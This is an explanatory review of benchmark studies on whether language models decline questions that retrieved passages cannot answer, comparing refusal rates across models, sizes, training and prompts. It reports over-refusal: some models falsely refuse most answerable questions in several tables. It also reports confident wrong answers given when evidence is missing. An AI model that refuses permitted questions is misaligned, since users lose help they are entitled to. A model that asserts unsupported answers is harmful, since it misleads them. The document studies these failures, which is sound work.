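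In *Knowing When You Don't Know*, Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues (2023) built NoMIRACL, a larger test in 18 languages. Native speakers wrote the questions and judged up to ten retrieved passages for each. In the non-relevant subset, none of the passages held the answer. Models only had to say whether an answer was present or reply "I don't know", without answering the question itself.

Averaged over all languages, Llama 2 and Microsoft's Orca-2 failed to refuse more than 80% of the questions whose passages lacked the answer. GPT-4 failed to refuse 35.5%, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters 26.8%, and Mistral's mixture-of-experts model Mixtral 17.4%. Mixtral and Llama 3 8B had low rates partly because they refused often, including on over 40% of the questions whose passages held the answer. In English, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 reported an answer for every question whose passages held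 one and for 97.6% of those whose passages did not, so its replies gave almost no indication of whether the answer was there.

Missed refusals were rarest in Swahili and Yoruba. Thakur and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that searches in these smaller Wikipedias return passages less similar to the question, which are easier to reject. A simpler explanation is that models may say "I don't know" more often in languages they read poorly. In the same study, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model also had its highest false refusal rates in Swahili and Yoruba, at 57.6% and 50.0%, against an average of 25.5%. The evidence that on-topic passages are harder than off-topic ones is therefore mostly indirect, and comes from the kinds of mistake that models make. The evidence for the comparison with an empty list is stronger, because Chandradevan and colleagues used the same questions for both.

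### The same models with and without sufficient context

A model that answers when it should refuse might be bad at noticing that the answer is missing, or it might misread passages in general. To separate the two, Joren and colleagues sorted questions by whether their context was sufficient to answer them and compared models on each group. They started with 115 question-context pairs from standard benchmarks, which human annotators labelled for sufficiency without using the answer key or any model's reply. They deliberately made the set difficult, with contexts that often mention a name from the question without supplying the answer.

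Labelling thousands of pairs by hand would be slow, so the researchers looked for a model that could do it. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro their definition and one worked example, and told it to break each question into smaller ones, answer those from the context, and then output 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient. Its labels matched the human ones 93.0% of the time, compared with 82.6% for TRUE, the entailment model used in ALCE, and 80.9% for a plain text search for the right answer. Only Gemini's method would work on a live question, because the other two need the answer in advance.

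The table shows how five models from 2024 performed on the human-labelled set. Gemini 1.5 Flash is a smaller model than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Gemma 2 is an open Google model with 27 billion parameters.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: refused | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: refused | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
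| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

With sufficient context, the three larger models were right 82–86% of the time, while Gemma got a quarter of the questions wrong. When the context was insufficient, every model refused at least half the time, but wrong answers still made up 15–40% of replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error rate rose the most, from 3.2% to 36.5%. A model that makes few errors on answerable questions may therefore still make many when the retrieved text lacks the answer.

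The two Gemini models are the best comparison of size in the table because they come from one family. Pro did slightly better than Flash when the context was sufficient, but when it was insufficient, Pro gave about 21 wrong answers, compared with Flash's 10. These counts are small because only 52 questions had insufficient context. GPT-4o gave 8 wrong answers on the same questions.

Joren and colleagues then used Gemini's labels on three larger sets: 452 questions from FreshQA, which covers facts that change over time, and 500 each from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which need several facts combined. The context was sufficient for 77.4% of the FreshQA questions but only 44.6% of the MuSiQue ones. With sufficient context, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o answered 83–89% of questions correctly on these two sets, while Gemma answered 27.5% correctly on FreshQA and 23.3% on MuSiQue. On HotpotQA, Gemma scored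 64.1%, close to the larger models' 67–72%. Joren and colleagues attribute this to HotpotQA's shorter contexts, so Gemma may have struggled mainly with long text.

Joren and colleagues also found that models refuse less often when given retrieved text. Gemini 1.5 Pro's refusals fell from 100% to 18.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84.1% to 52% and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. The researchers call this paradoxical and suggest that any context at all may make a model more confident. But retrieval also makes many questions answerable, so refusals should fall anyway. The wrong answers models give when the context is insufficient are better evidence of overconfidence.

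Many of the right answers that models gave without sufficient context came from memory. Others were lucky guesses, either on yes-or-no questions, where a guess has an even chance of being right, or on ambiguous questions, where the model happened to pick the intended meaning. Sometimes the context contained one of the two facts needed, and the model supplied the other from memory.

A system that refused whenever the context was insufficient would lose many of these correct answers. Joren and colleagues propose a less strict method called selective generation. A logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, combines the model's own estimate of the chance that its answer is right with a label from FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter grading model, for whether the context is sufficient. The system withholds the answer if the resulting score falls below a threshold. With a higher threshold, it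 answers fewer questions but gets a larger share of them right.

When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of the HotpotQA questions, adding the sufficiency label to its confidence raised the share of right answers by more than 5 points over using confidence alone. That is at least 17 more right answers among the roughly 350 questions answered. Gemma's gain on HotpotQA passed 10 points at the strictest thresholds. Gemma gained nothing on MuSiQue, where it was right so rarely that its own confidence already predicted most of its errors.

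### Questions that no search can answer

In the tests above, a better search or a fuller collection would usually have supplied the answer. For *HopRefusalBench*, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 889 questions that no search can answer. Some have a false premise, such as "Who designed the tunnel that replaced the Forth Bridge?", when no tunnel replaced it. Others ask for a fact that nobody knows, or leave out a necessary detail, such as which bridge the user means. Xie and colleagues hid each flaw in a chain of two to five steps, so a question might ask for the birthplace of the tunnel's designer.

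Ten models answered the questions twice, once from memory and once with up to eight searches of Wikipedia. The prompt did not mention refusal, and the models' thinking modes were off. Another model, GLM-5.1, sorted the replies and agreed with human graders on 75 of 86. Only a refusal that identified the actual flaw, or a request for the missing detail, counted as correct. The judge separated three other kinds of refusal:

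- A premature refusal gives up on an earlier step that does have an answer.
- A vague refusal names no specific problem.
- A wrongly reasoned refusal names a problem that isn't the real one.

In the table, "other refusals" combines these three, worked out from the remaining outcomes.

| Model | Right-reason refusals, no search | Right-reason refusals, search | Other refusals, search | Answered anyway, search | Ran out of searches |
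|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.4% | 42.9% | 1.9% | 50.6% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 32.5% | 29.5% | 4.2% | 59.8% | 6.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6% | 26.8% | 3.2% | 46.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5% | 25.2% | 2.0% | 72.7% | 0.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 36.8% | 24.0% | 2.2% | 39.9% | 33.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.5% | 18.7% | 1.5% | 39.4% | 40.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.6% | 17.0% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 47.0% |
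| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.4% | 16.2% | 2.9% | 26.1% | 54.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 26.1% | 15.6% | 0.7% | 32.5% | 51.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.5% | 13.8% | 0.2% | 35.5% | 50.4% |

When models with search refused, they gave the right reason in 84.7–98.4% of cases, depending on the model. GLM-5.1 refused only 125 times and identified the real flaw in 123 of those cases. The main failure was that models seldom refused. Without search, refusals for other reasons were more common, making up about 18% of all replies from Qwen3.6-27B and 13% from Claude Sonnet 5.

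Search reduced right-reason refusals in nine of the ten models. With search, models lost 20–67% of the correct refusals they had given from memory, and correctly refused only 4–17% of the questions where they had previously failed. The share of questions that models answered anyway rose only for GPT-5.4, by 3.9 points, and Qwen3.6-35B, by 0.5. Much of the decline in refusals came from runs that used all eight searches and ended without a reply. Xie and colleagues stopped these runs at that point, whereas Chandradevan and colleagues asked for a final answer after the eighth search. A product that also asked for a final answer might turn the unfinished runs into refusals or into wrong answers, but we can't tell which from the benchmark.

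The type of flaw mattered a lot. With search, models refused for the right reason on 17–59% of questions with a false premise, 11–27% of those with an unknown fact and only 1–12% of those with a missing detail. A search can turn up text that contradicts a false premise, but it can't do that for a missing detail, and a model can easily pick a likely bridge entity and carry on. All ten models also did better when the flaw came at the end of the chain. Qwen3.5-397B refused for the right reason on 55.4% of those questions, compared with 29.6% when the flaw came first and later steps depended on it.

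### Does memory fill the gap?

A model may answer when it should refuse because it supplies the missing fact from what it learned in training. If so, it should refuse more reliably when a document describes people and places that do not exist, because it learned nothing about them.

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) can test what models do when the text lacks the answer. It uses the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, with 12 questions about each. Every document also has ten fictitious copies with different names, dates and numbers. Rules keep each copy consistent, so that events stay in order and parts still add up to their totals. Some of the questions ask for information that neither the original nor the copies contain, and models should refuse to answer those.

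Using fictitious documents had a weak and inconsistent effect on refusals. On questions that would have needed reasoning, four of the nine models refused more reliably with the fictitious documents and five less reliably. The standard version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 improved by 4.2 points, while the version trained to reason got worse by 5.5. On questions that would only have needed a fact copied out, six models improved and three got worse, all by less than 3 points. Tighidet and colleagues see a hint that models are more likely to answer when the subject is familiar, but they say the effect is not statistically significant.

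Familiarity had a clearer effect on questions that the documents did answer. On reasoning questions whose answers depended on the replaced details, all nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower when the documents were fictitious. But the real-world answer accounted for only 1.0–3.2% of their errors on these questions.

Some models answer from memory when the passages lack the answer. Chandradevan and colleagues deleted every passage with the answer, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 still answered about 37% of the questions correctly. But across all the models they tested, 65% of the wrong answers given with ordinary passages were copied from one of those passages. RGB also suggests copying, since the models answered most of its questions even though these came from news they were unlikely to have memorized. Copying could also explain the weak result in *MemoReason*, because its fictitious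 documents keep a model from relying on memory of the subject but still contain many names and dates it could copy.

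## Do larger models refuse more accurately?

Larger models sometimes refuse more accurately than smaller ones from the same family, but the gains are uneven, and a small model can beat a much larger one from another family. Refusing accurately means refusing the questions that the passages can't answer and answering the rest. A model can easily get better at one by getting worse at the other. In the Sufficient Context tests, for example, Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly better than the smaller Flash when the context was sufficient, but gave more wrong answers when it was insufficient.

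The broadest evidence comes from RefusalBench, which Muhamed and colleagues ran on more than 30 model variants in June and July 2025. Two of the three open families they tested improved with size, although they write in their abstract that scale does not improve performance.

### How RefusalBench spoils a question

Muhamed and colleagues started with 100 questions from Natural Questions, each with one Wikipedia passage. All the leading models in the study could answer these questions, so later failures should come from the changes and not from the difficulty of the original questions.

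To make the changes, the researchers compiled 176 instructions, which they call levers, for introducing defects into a question or its passage. The six defects are ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail and a request for opinion. Each has about ten levers at low, medium and high intensity. At low intensity the question should still be answerable, and the model should answer it. At medium and high intensity the model should refuse.

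For missing information, one low-intensity change deletes a car's colour from the passage when the question is about the car's top speed. A medium-intensity change replaces a price with "an undisclosed amount". A high-intensity change supplies a passage about Italian Renaissance art for a question about Brazil's exports.

Here is one full example, which uses an ambiguity lever:

- The original question is "When did the East India Company take control of India?" The passage reads "The East India Company gained a foothold in India in 1611", and the expected answer is 1611.
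- The lever shortens the name in the question to "the company" and adds a sentence to the passage about the Dutch East India Company, which had posts in India at the same time.
- "The company" could now be British or Dutch, so the model should refuse and give ambiguity as the reason.

The example is also flawed. Gaining a foothold in a country is different from taking control of it, so a careful reader might refuse to answer the original question too.

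Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Amazon's Nova Pro wrote the spoiled versions and checked each one against seven criteria, such as whether it followed the lever and reached the intended intensity. The researchers sampled 1,600 of the versions that all four models approved. Of these, 536 should still be answerable.

A second benchmark has 1,506 questions, built in the same way from GaRAGe, a dataset of longer questions with several documents each. For each question, the model gets ten passages, at most five of them relevant. One human expert checked 180 questions from each benchmark and passed 93.1% of the single-document ones and 88.3% of the multi-document ones.

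Some of the low-intensity questions are open to dispute. One published example asks what a Mars rover's new lidar sensor found. The passage doesn't mention a lidar sensor. It says the rover found traces of water with its drill, and the expected answer is "traces of water". But the test prompt tells models to refuse if a question assumes something that the passage does not support. RefusalBench would therefore count a refusal here as false even though the model had followed its instructions. On average, models refused about 9% of the answerable single-document questions on the grounds that the question had a false premise.

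### A refusal with the wrong reason counts as a failure

The prompt lists a code for each of the six defects and one for anything else. A model that refuses must reply with only the code. If several fit, it must use the one that comes first in a fixed order. Refusal accuracy is the share of unanswerable questions for which the model gives the right code.

Refusal accuracy depends on whether a model notices that something is wrong, names the problem, and follows the required format. GPT-4o refused 95.7% of the unanswerable single-document questions but gave the right code in only 54.1% of those refusals, so its refusal accuracy was 51.8%.

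Models had the most trouble naming the problem when the passage had the wrong level of detail. In the prompt's example, the question asks for the average salary at a company, but the passage gives the salaries of only two of its fifty employees. Models answered just 6% of such questions on average, but they labelled 82% of them as missing information, which counts as a failure. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best score on this defect, 31.1%. A refusal with either label would serve most users equally well.

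Ambiguity was a more serious problem, because models answered half of the ambiguous questions instead of refusing. Their low scores on this defect come mostly from these missed refusals rather than from wrong codes.

The table shows the nine leading models, in order of refusal accuracy on the single-document benchmark.

| Model | Refusal accuracy, one document | False refusals | Missed refusals | Refusal accuracy, ten passages | False refusals | Missed refusals |
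|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.0% | 32.2% | 10.9% | 36.1% | 26.4% | 47.0% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 67.5% | 33.0% | 11.0% | 45.9% | 42.4% | 35.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.2% | 42.3% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 41.1% | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.3% | 36.7% | 10.1% | 47.4% | 53.6% | 29.7% |
| Nova Pro | 57.8% | 29.3% | 13.6% | 35.5% | 79.6% | 10.0% |
| o4-mini | 52.0% | 17.8% | 21.5% | 26.2% | 32.9% | 47.9% |
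| GPT-4o | 51.8% | 62.8% | 4.3% | 39.9% | 89.1% | 6.0% |
| Nova Premier | 47.9% | 29.3% | 15.7% | 27.9% | 20.7% | 53.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 25.5% | 15.0% | 27.8% | 28.7% | 47.1% |

The best refusal accuracy was 73.0% with one document and 47.4% with ten passages. On questions with missing information, models gave the right refusal code an average of 88% of the time with one document but only 29% with ten passages, where they answered 57% of the questions. Some of those answers may have been legitimate, because a fact deleted from one passage may still appear in another. The human expert rejected about 13% of the multi-document questions with missing information.

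The high false refusal rates, such as GPT-4o's 62.8% and 89.1%, were measured only on questions that a lever had slightly damaged. These models answered all the undamaged single-document originals correctly, so their false refusal rates on ordinary questions would probably be much lower.

Models with fewer missed refusals tended to have more false refusals. Muhamed and colleagues report a correlation of −0.78 between the two rates on the single-document benchmark. The rates in the table give a stronger correlation, about −0.91 with one document and −0.99 with ten passages, so the published figure may cover a different set of models. The models seem to differ more in how willing they are to refuse than in how well they can tell which questions they should refuse.

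Refusal accuracy is a poor way to compare product tiers because it ignores false refusals. Nova Pro has a higher refusal accuracy than Nova Premier, the tier above it, on both benchmarks. But on the ten-passage benchmark, Nova Pro refused 79.6% of the answerable questions, compared with 20.7% for Premier.

A fairer measure averages the share of answerable questions that a model attempted and the share of unanswerable questions that it refused for any reason. A model that always refuses or never refuses scores 50%.

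| Tiers compared | One document | Ten passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet (lower) | 78.5% | 63.3% |
| Claude 4 Opus (higher) | 78.0% | 61.1% |
| Nova Pro (lower) | 78.6% | 55.2% |
| Nova Premier (higher) | 77.5% | 62.8% |

The results for these four models show no general advantage for the higher tier. With one document, the tiers are about equal. With ten passages, Premier is clearly better than Pro, but Opus is slightly worse than Sonnet.

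Model tiers from 2026 can differ more in when they refuse. *The Future of Facts* (2026) tested models on factual questions from memory, without any passages. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused more often when a question seemed harder, while the smaller Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite never refused. But the GPT-5.4 models all adjusted how often they refused to the difficulty of the question, so being a smaller tier does not by itself stop a model from refusing.

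Muhamed and colleagues also asked the leading models to state their confidence. The models chose the highest level, "very confident", for between 73% and 99% of their replies. Claude 4 Sonnet was right in 68.5% of its "very confident" replies and GPT-4.1 in 40.6%. A refusal with the wrong code again counted as wrong, so some of this overconfidence was about the reason for refusing rather than whether to refuse.

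### Three open families from 0.5B to 72B

Muhamed and colleagues studied the effect of model size directly by running the single-document benchmark on three families of open models. Answer accuracy in the table is the share of answerable questions a model answered correctly.

| Family | Sizes | Released | Refusal accuracy | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | 1B to 32B | November 2024 to April 2025 | Rises at every step, from 5.1% to 19.3% | Peaks at 52.4% at 7B |
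| Llama 3.1 | 8B and 70B | July 2024 | 3.1 times as high at 70B | Slightly lower at 70B |
| Qwen 1.5 | 0.5B to 72B | February 2024 | Below 17% at every size | Jumps from 13.0% at 4B to 56.1% at 7B |

The abstract's claim that scale does not improve performance fits Qwen but not OLMo-2 or Llama. The discussion section's claim that scale alone can't solve the problem fits the results better. Refusing and answering also improved at different model sizes. Qwen became far better at answering between 4B and 7B without becoming much better at refusing, while Llama did the reverse between 8B and 70B.

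All the OLMo-2 and Qwen scores are very low, however. Missing information is the right reason for 184 of the 1,064 unanswerable questions, so a model that gave that reason every time would score about 17%. No Qwen model scored higher than that, and the largest OLMo-2 model barely did. The 17% is approximate because the published scores don't quite fit the published mix of questions. Weighted by that mix, Claude 4 Sonnet's scores on the six defects would average 67%, not the published 73.0%.

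It is also unclear which ability improved. Muhamed and colleagues break down false and missed refusals only for the leading models. Larger OLMo-2 models might be better at noticing defects, at naming them, or just at replying with a code when told to. A small model that wrote "the passage does not say" instead of a code would have noticed the problem but might have earned no credit.

The age of these models limits what they can show about current ones. The newest came out in April 2025, and Qwen 1.5 was more than a year old when the researchers tested it. The 7B and 13B versions of OLMo-2 came out in November 2024, the 32B in March 2025 and the 1B in April 2025, so some of the difference between them may come from changes in training.

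Later models of similar size can do much better on other tests. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tests the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of OLMo 3. After a single search, the model correctly refused 56.3% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 95.7% of the answerable ones. Qwen3 at the same size refused 52.3% and attempted 99.0%. These scores aren't directly comparable with RefusalBench's because the questions and scoring differ, but they suggest that a 32B model today may not refuse as poorly as OLMo-2 did.

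### Does preference training help?

If size explains only part of the difference, training may explain some of the rest. Muhamed and colleagues compared two versions of each OLMo-2 model, one trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and one with direct preference optimisation (DPO). SFT trains a model to imitate example replies. DPO takes pairs of replies to the same prompt and adjusts the model's weights to make the better reply in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

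| OLMo-2 size | Change in answer accuracy, DPO against SFT | Change in refusal accuracy, DPO against SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | +10.4 points | −4.0 points |
| 7B | −4.0 points | +11.6 points |
| 13B | +16.2 points | +2.9 points |
| 32B | +18.1 points | +0.9 points |
| Average | +10.2 points | +2.8 points |

DPO lowered refusal accuracy by 4.0 points at 1B, according to the paper's chart, which is the source of these figures. This contradicts the paper's text, which reports a consistent improvement at all sizes. The average change printed on the chart, 2.8 points, is only possible if the change at 1B was negative. With about 1,060 unanswerable questions, the fall at 1B is too large to attribute to chance, while the gain at 32B is small enough to be noise.

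The steady rise in OLMo-2's refusal accuracy with model size, from 5.1% to 19.3%, was measured on the DPO versions. Subtracting the change from DPO gives the SFT versions a refusal accuracy of about 9% at 1B, 5% at 7B and 18% at 32B. Without preference training, the 7B model did worse than the 1B model.

Muhamed and colleagues conclude that developers can train models to refuse well, and cite the Claude models' strong results as further support. Their DPO comparison is weak evidence for this because only the 7B model gained much. Ordinary preference data may reward helpful answers more than well-judged refusals, which would explain why answer accuracy rose far more than refusal accuracy on average.

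Training models to refuse unanswerable questions looks more promising than making them larger. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to refuse such questions and explain what was wrong with them. The model matched or beat much larger models that had no such training. Among the larger models, refusals did not improve steadily with size.

### Small models with the answer in the passage

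RefusalBench shows little about how the smallest models fail. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) studied these failures more closely by testing models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

Pandey first asked each model every question without passages. A question counted as known to that model if the reply exactly matched the answer key, and as unknown otherwise. Pandey then asked again with passages. In one version, an ordinary search chose the passages. In another, called the oracle condition, the first passage always contained the text of the right answer. This was possible for 756 questions, and only the four smaller models took the oracle test.

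| | SmolLM2 360M | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions known without passages | 1.3% | 9.0% | 13.6% | 18.5% |
| Unknown questions, right with ordinary search | 0% | 4.6% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unknown questions, right with oracle passage | 0% | 10.0% | 12.8% | 14.6% |
| Known questions, still right with oracle passage | 0% | 43.0% | 54.4% | 58.4% |
| Refusals as a share of oracle failures | 0% | 20% | 7% | 24% |

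The larger models used the oracle passage more successfully, but even the 7B model matched the answer key on only 14.6% of the unknown questions. When given passages, it also missed 41.6% of the questions it had answered correctly without them. Most failed replies had little or no overlap with the passage. For example, when asked which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, the 3B model described the peninsula as a large body of water.

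Refusals show no trend with model size. They make up 20% of failures at 1.5B, 7% at 3B and 24% at 7B, or roughly 17%, 6% and 19% of all oracle questions. The three models belong to one family, and Pandey suggests that their developer tuned them differently. Every oracle passage was supposed to hold the answer, so these figures cover only false refusals and do not measure how often the models refused when they should have.

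Strict matching is one good reason to doubt the very low scores. When asked for the capital of Australia, the 3B model replied "The capital of Australia is Canberra" with a few words about its history, and Pandey's scoring marked this wrong. Accepting such replies would raise the 7B model's score on unknown questions from 14.6% to about 21%. Strict matching may also exaggerate how many known answers were lost, if models wrote longer replies when given a passage.

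The oracle passages are a bigger problem, because Pandey chose them for containing the answer's text, not for supporting the answer. A passage can mention Andrew Lloyd Webber without stating that he wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*. A model given that passage would be correct to refuse to name the composer under the source-bound rule, but Pandey would count the refusal as a failure. This is more likely with HotpotQA, because its questions usually need facts from two articles and each passage was only 100 words long. Dropping the lowest-scoring 15% of oracle passages changed Pandey's results by no more than one point, but this does not show that the remaining passages were sufficient.

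Pandey also ran the four smaller models at 4 bits per parameter, which can reduce accuracy. Pandey checked for this by testing Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits on 200 questions with ordinary search. Its accuracy still fell from 24.0% without passages to 16.5–17.5% with them, so compression can't explain why passages did harm. The check did not include oracle passages.

A second study suggests that the passages and the scoring are the main causes. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini, also at 4 bits and on questions from the same two datasets. Setiawan used the passages that the datasets pair with each question and had the models put their answers in a separate field, which discouraged long replies. Of the answers they gave, 56.9% matched the key exactly, while Pandey's 7B model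 scored about 23% across known and unknown questions combined. Setiawan's figure leaves out refusals, which makes the models look slightly better, but the gap is still large.

Setiawan's models also answered no more than 3% of questions when they were given five on-topic passages that lacked the answer and told to decline if the context was insufficient. In the RGB test, the 6- and 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 failed to refuse at least 59% of the English questions. The newer models had an easier task in one respect, because the required format made them choose between "answer" and "abstain" every time. Still, Setiawan's result suggests that small models can recognise when an answer is missing, and that RefusalBench's codes may hide some of that ability.

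Small models are not always the most cautious either. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) measured how often models refused questions that their passages did answer. Llama 3.1 8B refused 21.3% of them, and a Qwen3 reasoning model with 235 billion parameters refused 12.0%. The paper suggests that small models refuse when their reasoning is too weak to find the answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest rate, 25.9%.

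### Scaling within one family, using images

The cleanest results on size within a single model family come from a test that uses images instead of text. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced AbstainEQA, a benchmark of embodied question answering, in which a model answers questions about a home from what a robot's camera has seen. A user might ask whether the bathroom floor is wet when the robot has never entered the bathroom.

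Human annotators wrote 1,636 questions that a model should refuse, and the researchers paired them with 1,636 answerable ones from an earlier benchmark. Some of the unanswerable questions require an action, such as opening a box. Others have several possible meanings, depend on taste, need information the camera did not capture, or mention an object that isn't there. The scores count a refusal whichever reason code the model chooses.

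The table covers the standard and reasoning ("thinking") versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models. The false refusal rates are calculated from the precision and recall the researchers report.

| Size | Right refusals, standard | False refusals, standard | Right refusals, thinking | False refusals, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 23.6% | 11.9% | 25.6% | 8.6% |
| 4B | 27.9% | 6.7% | 27.1% | 6.1% |
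| 8B | 33.9% | 7.5% | 27.0% | 5.3% |
| 32B | 31.3% | 4.5% | 21.7% | 2.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that scaling improves refusal within a family. That holds for the standard models up to 8B, but the 32B model refused slightly fewer unanswerable questions than the 8B one. It also wrongly refused fewer answerable questions, which their claim about recall doesn't cover. Across both kinds of question, the standard models handled 55.9% correctly at 2B, 63.2% at 8B and 63.4% at 32B, so nearly all the gain came between 2B and 8B. The thinking versions stayed between 58% and 61%, with no clear trend.

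Even these gains may come partly from the wording of the questions. When Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on some of the data, it refused 83.3% of the unanswerable questions, and the same share when they replaced the images with random ones. A simple classifier given only the words in each question identified 85.1% of the unanswerable ones. Questions beginning with "who" were often unanswerable, for example, so a model could do well without using the images of the home.

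Across families, the link between size and refusal disappears. This table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model refused.

| Model | Right refusals |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 28.6% |
| GPT-4o | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.8% |
| Humans | 91.2% |

A 4-billion-parameter open model refused more of these questions than GPT-5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused almost none. AbstentionBench, a 2025 collection of 20 datasets, likewise found that scale made little difference. Claude's result is surprising because its predecessor, Claude 4 Sonnet, had the best refusal accuracy on RefusalBench's single-document questions. The two tests use different inputs and instructions. RefusalBench's prompt specifies when to refuse, while the scores above come from a prompt without that guidance.

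Wu and colleagues found that adding a note that some questions might call for a refusal made Qwen2.5-VL 7B refuse more often but didn't make it any better at judging when to refuse. Its correct refusals rose from 28.6% to 75.9%, a far bigger change than any they found between model sizes. But its false refusals also rose, from about 9% to 58%, and the share of questions it handled correctly fell from 60.0% to 59.1%.

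## Do models obey an instruction to refuse?

Models usually refuse more often when the prompt asks them to, and rewording the prompt can affect refusals more than a large change in model size. But the instruction often makes models refuse answerable questions too, and they seem to follow it less reliably when the prompt contains many other instructions. In *EnterpriseRAG*, where a typical prompt has about eight requirements, the best of 13 models refused fewer than half of the questions it should have refused.

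### Kinds of refusal instruction

Some prompts, such as the one in HopRefusalBench, do not mention refusal. Others contain a rule to use only the supplied passages and to say "I don't know" if they lack the answer. In RefusalBench, Muhamed and colleagues add a list of codes for the model to choose from, which also tests whether it can identify the defect.

A prompt can also allow refusals without a rule for when to use them. Setiawan removed the plain rule but kept the forced choice between "answer" and "abstain". Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B still answered fewer than 4% of the questions whose passages lacked the answer, so the rule could make little difference to them. It made more difference to Phi-4-mini, the smallest model, which answered 26.7% of such questions from Natural Questions without the rule and 1.0% with it.

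Models may choose an added refusal option whatever its label. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) studied true-or-false and multiple-choice questions with the added option "Unknown". Models chose this option just as often when its label was a random word, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The paper attributes this behavior to instruction tuning. A model that picks "abstain" from a fixed set of options therefore may not have judged the evidence.

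### Judging the evidence and holding back

A model can fail to obey a refusal rule at either of two steps. It has to recognise that the passages lack the answer, and then hold back an answer it could have given, which goes against its training to be helpful.

The search experiment by Chandradevan and colleagues helps to separate these failures. Qwen3-8B's refusal rate on Natural Questions rose from 15.2% with ordinary passages to 90.7% when the search tool reported that it had found no reliable results, so that the model no longer had to judge any passages. The model could follow an instruction to refuse, and its failures to refuse with ordinary passages came mostly from not recognizing that it should.

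Claude Opus 5.5 still hardly ever refused, because it kept answering from memory. The prompt told it to use the search tool but did not forbid answers from memory, so this was not exactly disobedience. Without a clearer rule about answering from memory, a better detector of missing evidence would do little to make Opus refuse more often.

### EnterpriseRAG: one rule among many

Miao and colleagues started with 491 real queries from the logs of Chinese business systems. The queries cover energy, medicine, law, finance, Communist Party affairs and web search. To each query they attached an average of 8.4 requirements, which fall into three groups:

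- Persona rules set the model's role and its audience.
- Output rules set the format, length and style.
- Knowledge protocols cover the handling of evidence, such as when to cite a source, report a conflict or admit that information is missing.

They then paired the queries with faulty search results to make 983 items.

| Retrieval fault | What the documents contain | Items | Items that occurred naturally |
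|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Irrelevant text on similar topics | 447 | 447 |
| Knowledge gap | Related text without enough evidence | 227 | 12 |
| Factual conflict | Statements that contradict each other | 309 | 27 |

One legal item shows how the requirements interact. A first-time offender stole goods worth less than 500 yuan and faces five days' detention. The user asks whether administrative reconsideration, a review by the authorities rather than a court, could lighten the penalty. The prompt has 12 requirements, including a numbered list and citations of at least two laws. If the documents do not answer the question directly, the model must write "Based on existing materials, I cannot directly answer your question."

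The search returned 20 documents but not the law on administrative reconsideration. The standard version of Qwen3-235B produced a numbered list with citations, but based it on an article about what courts may do. The reasoning version identified the law as missing and wrote the required refusal sentence.

Miao and colleagues score this kind of obedience in two ways. Loose adherence is the share of requirements that a reply satisfies, and strict adherence is the share of replies that satisfy every requirement. A reply that meets 11 of 12 requirements scores 92% on loose adherence and 0% on strict adherence. Software checks the format rules, and an LLM judge, Kimi K2 Thinking, checks the rest.

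The strict score depends on how the judge treats rules that clash. In the legal item, the reasoning version replied with only the refusal sentence, so it cited no laws and gave no list. Miao and colleagues still counted the reply as meeting all 12 requirements. That is a sensible reading, but a more literal judge would have failed the reply.

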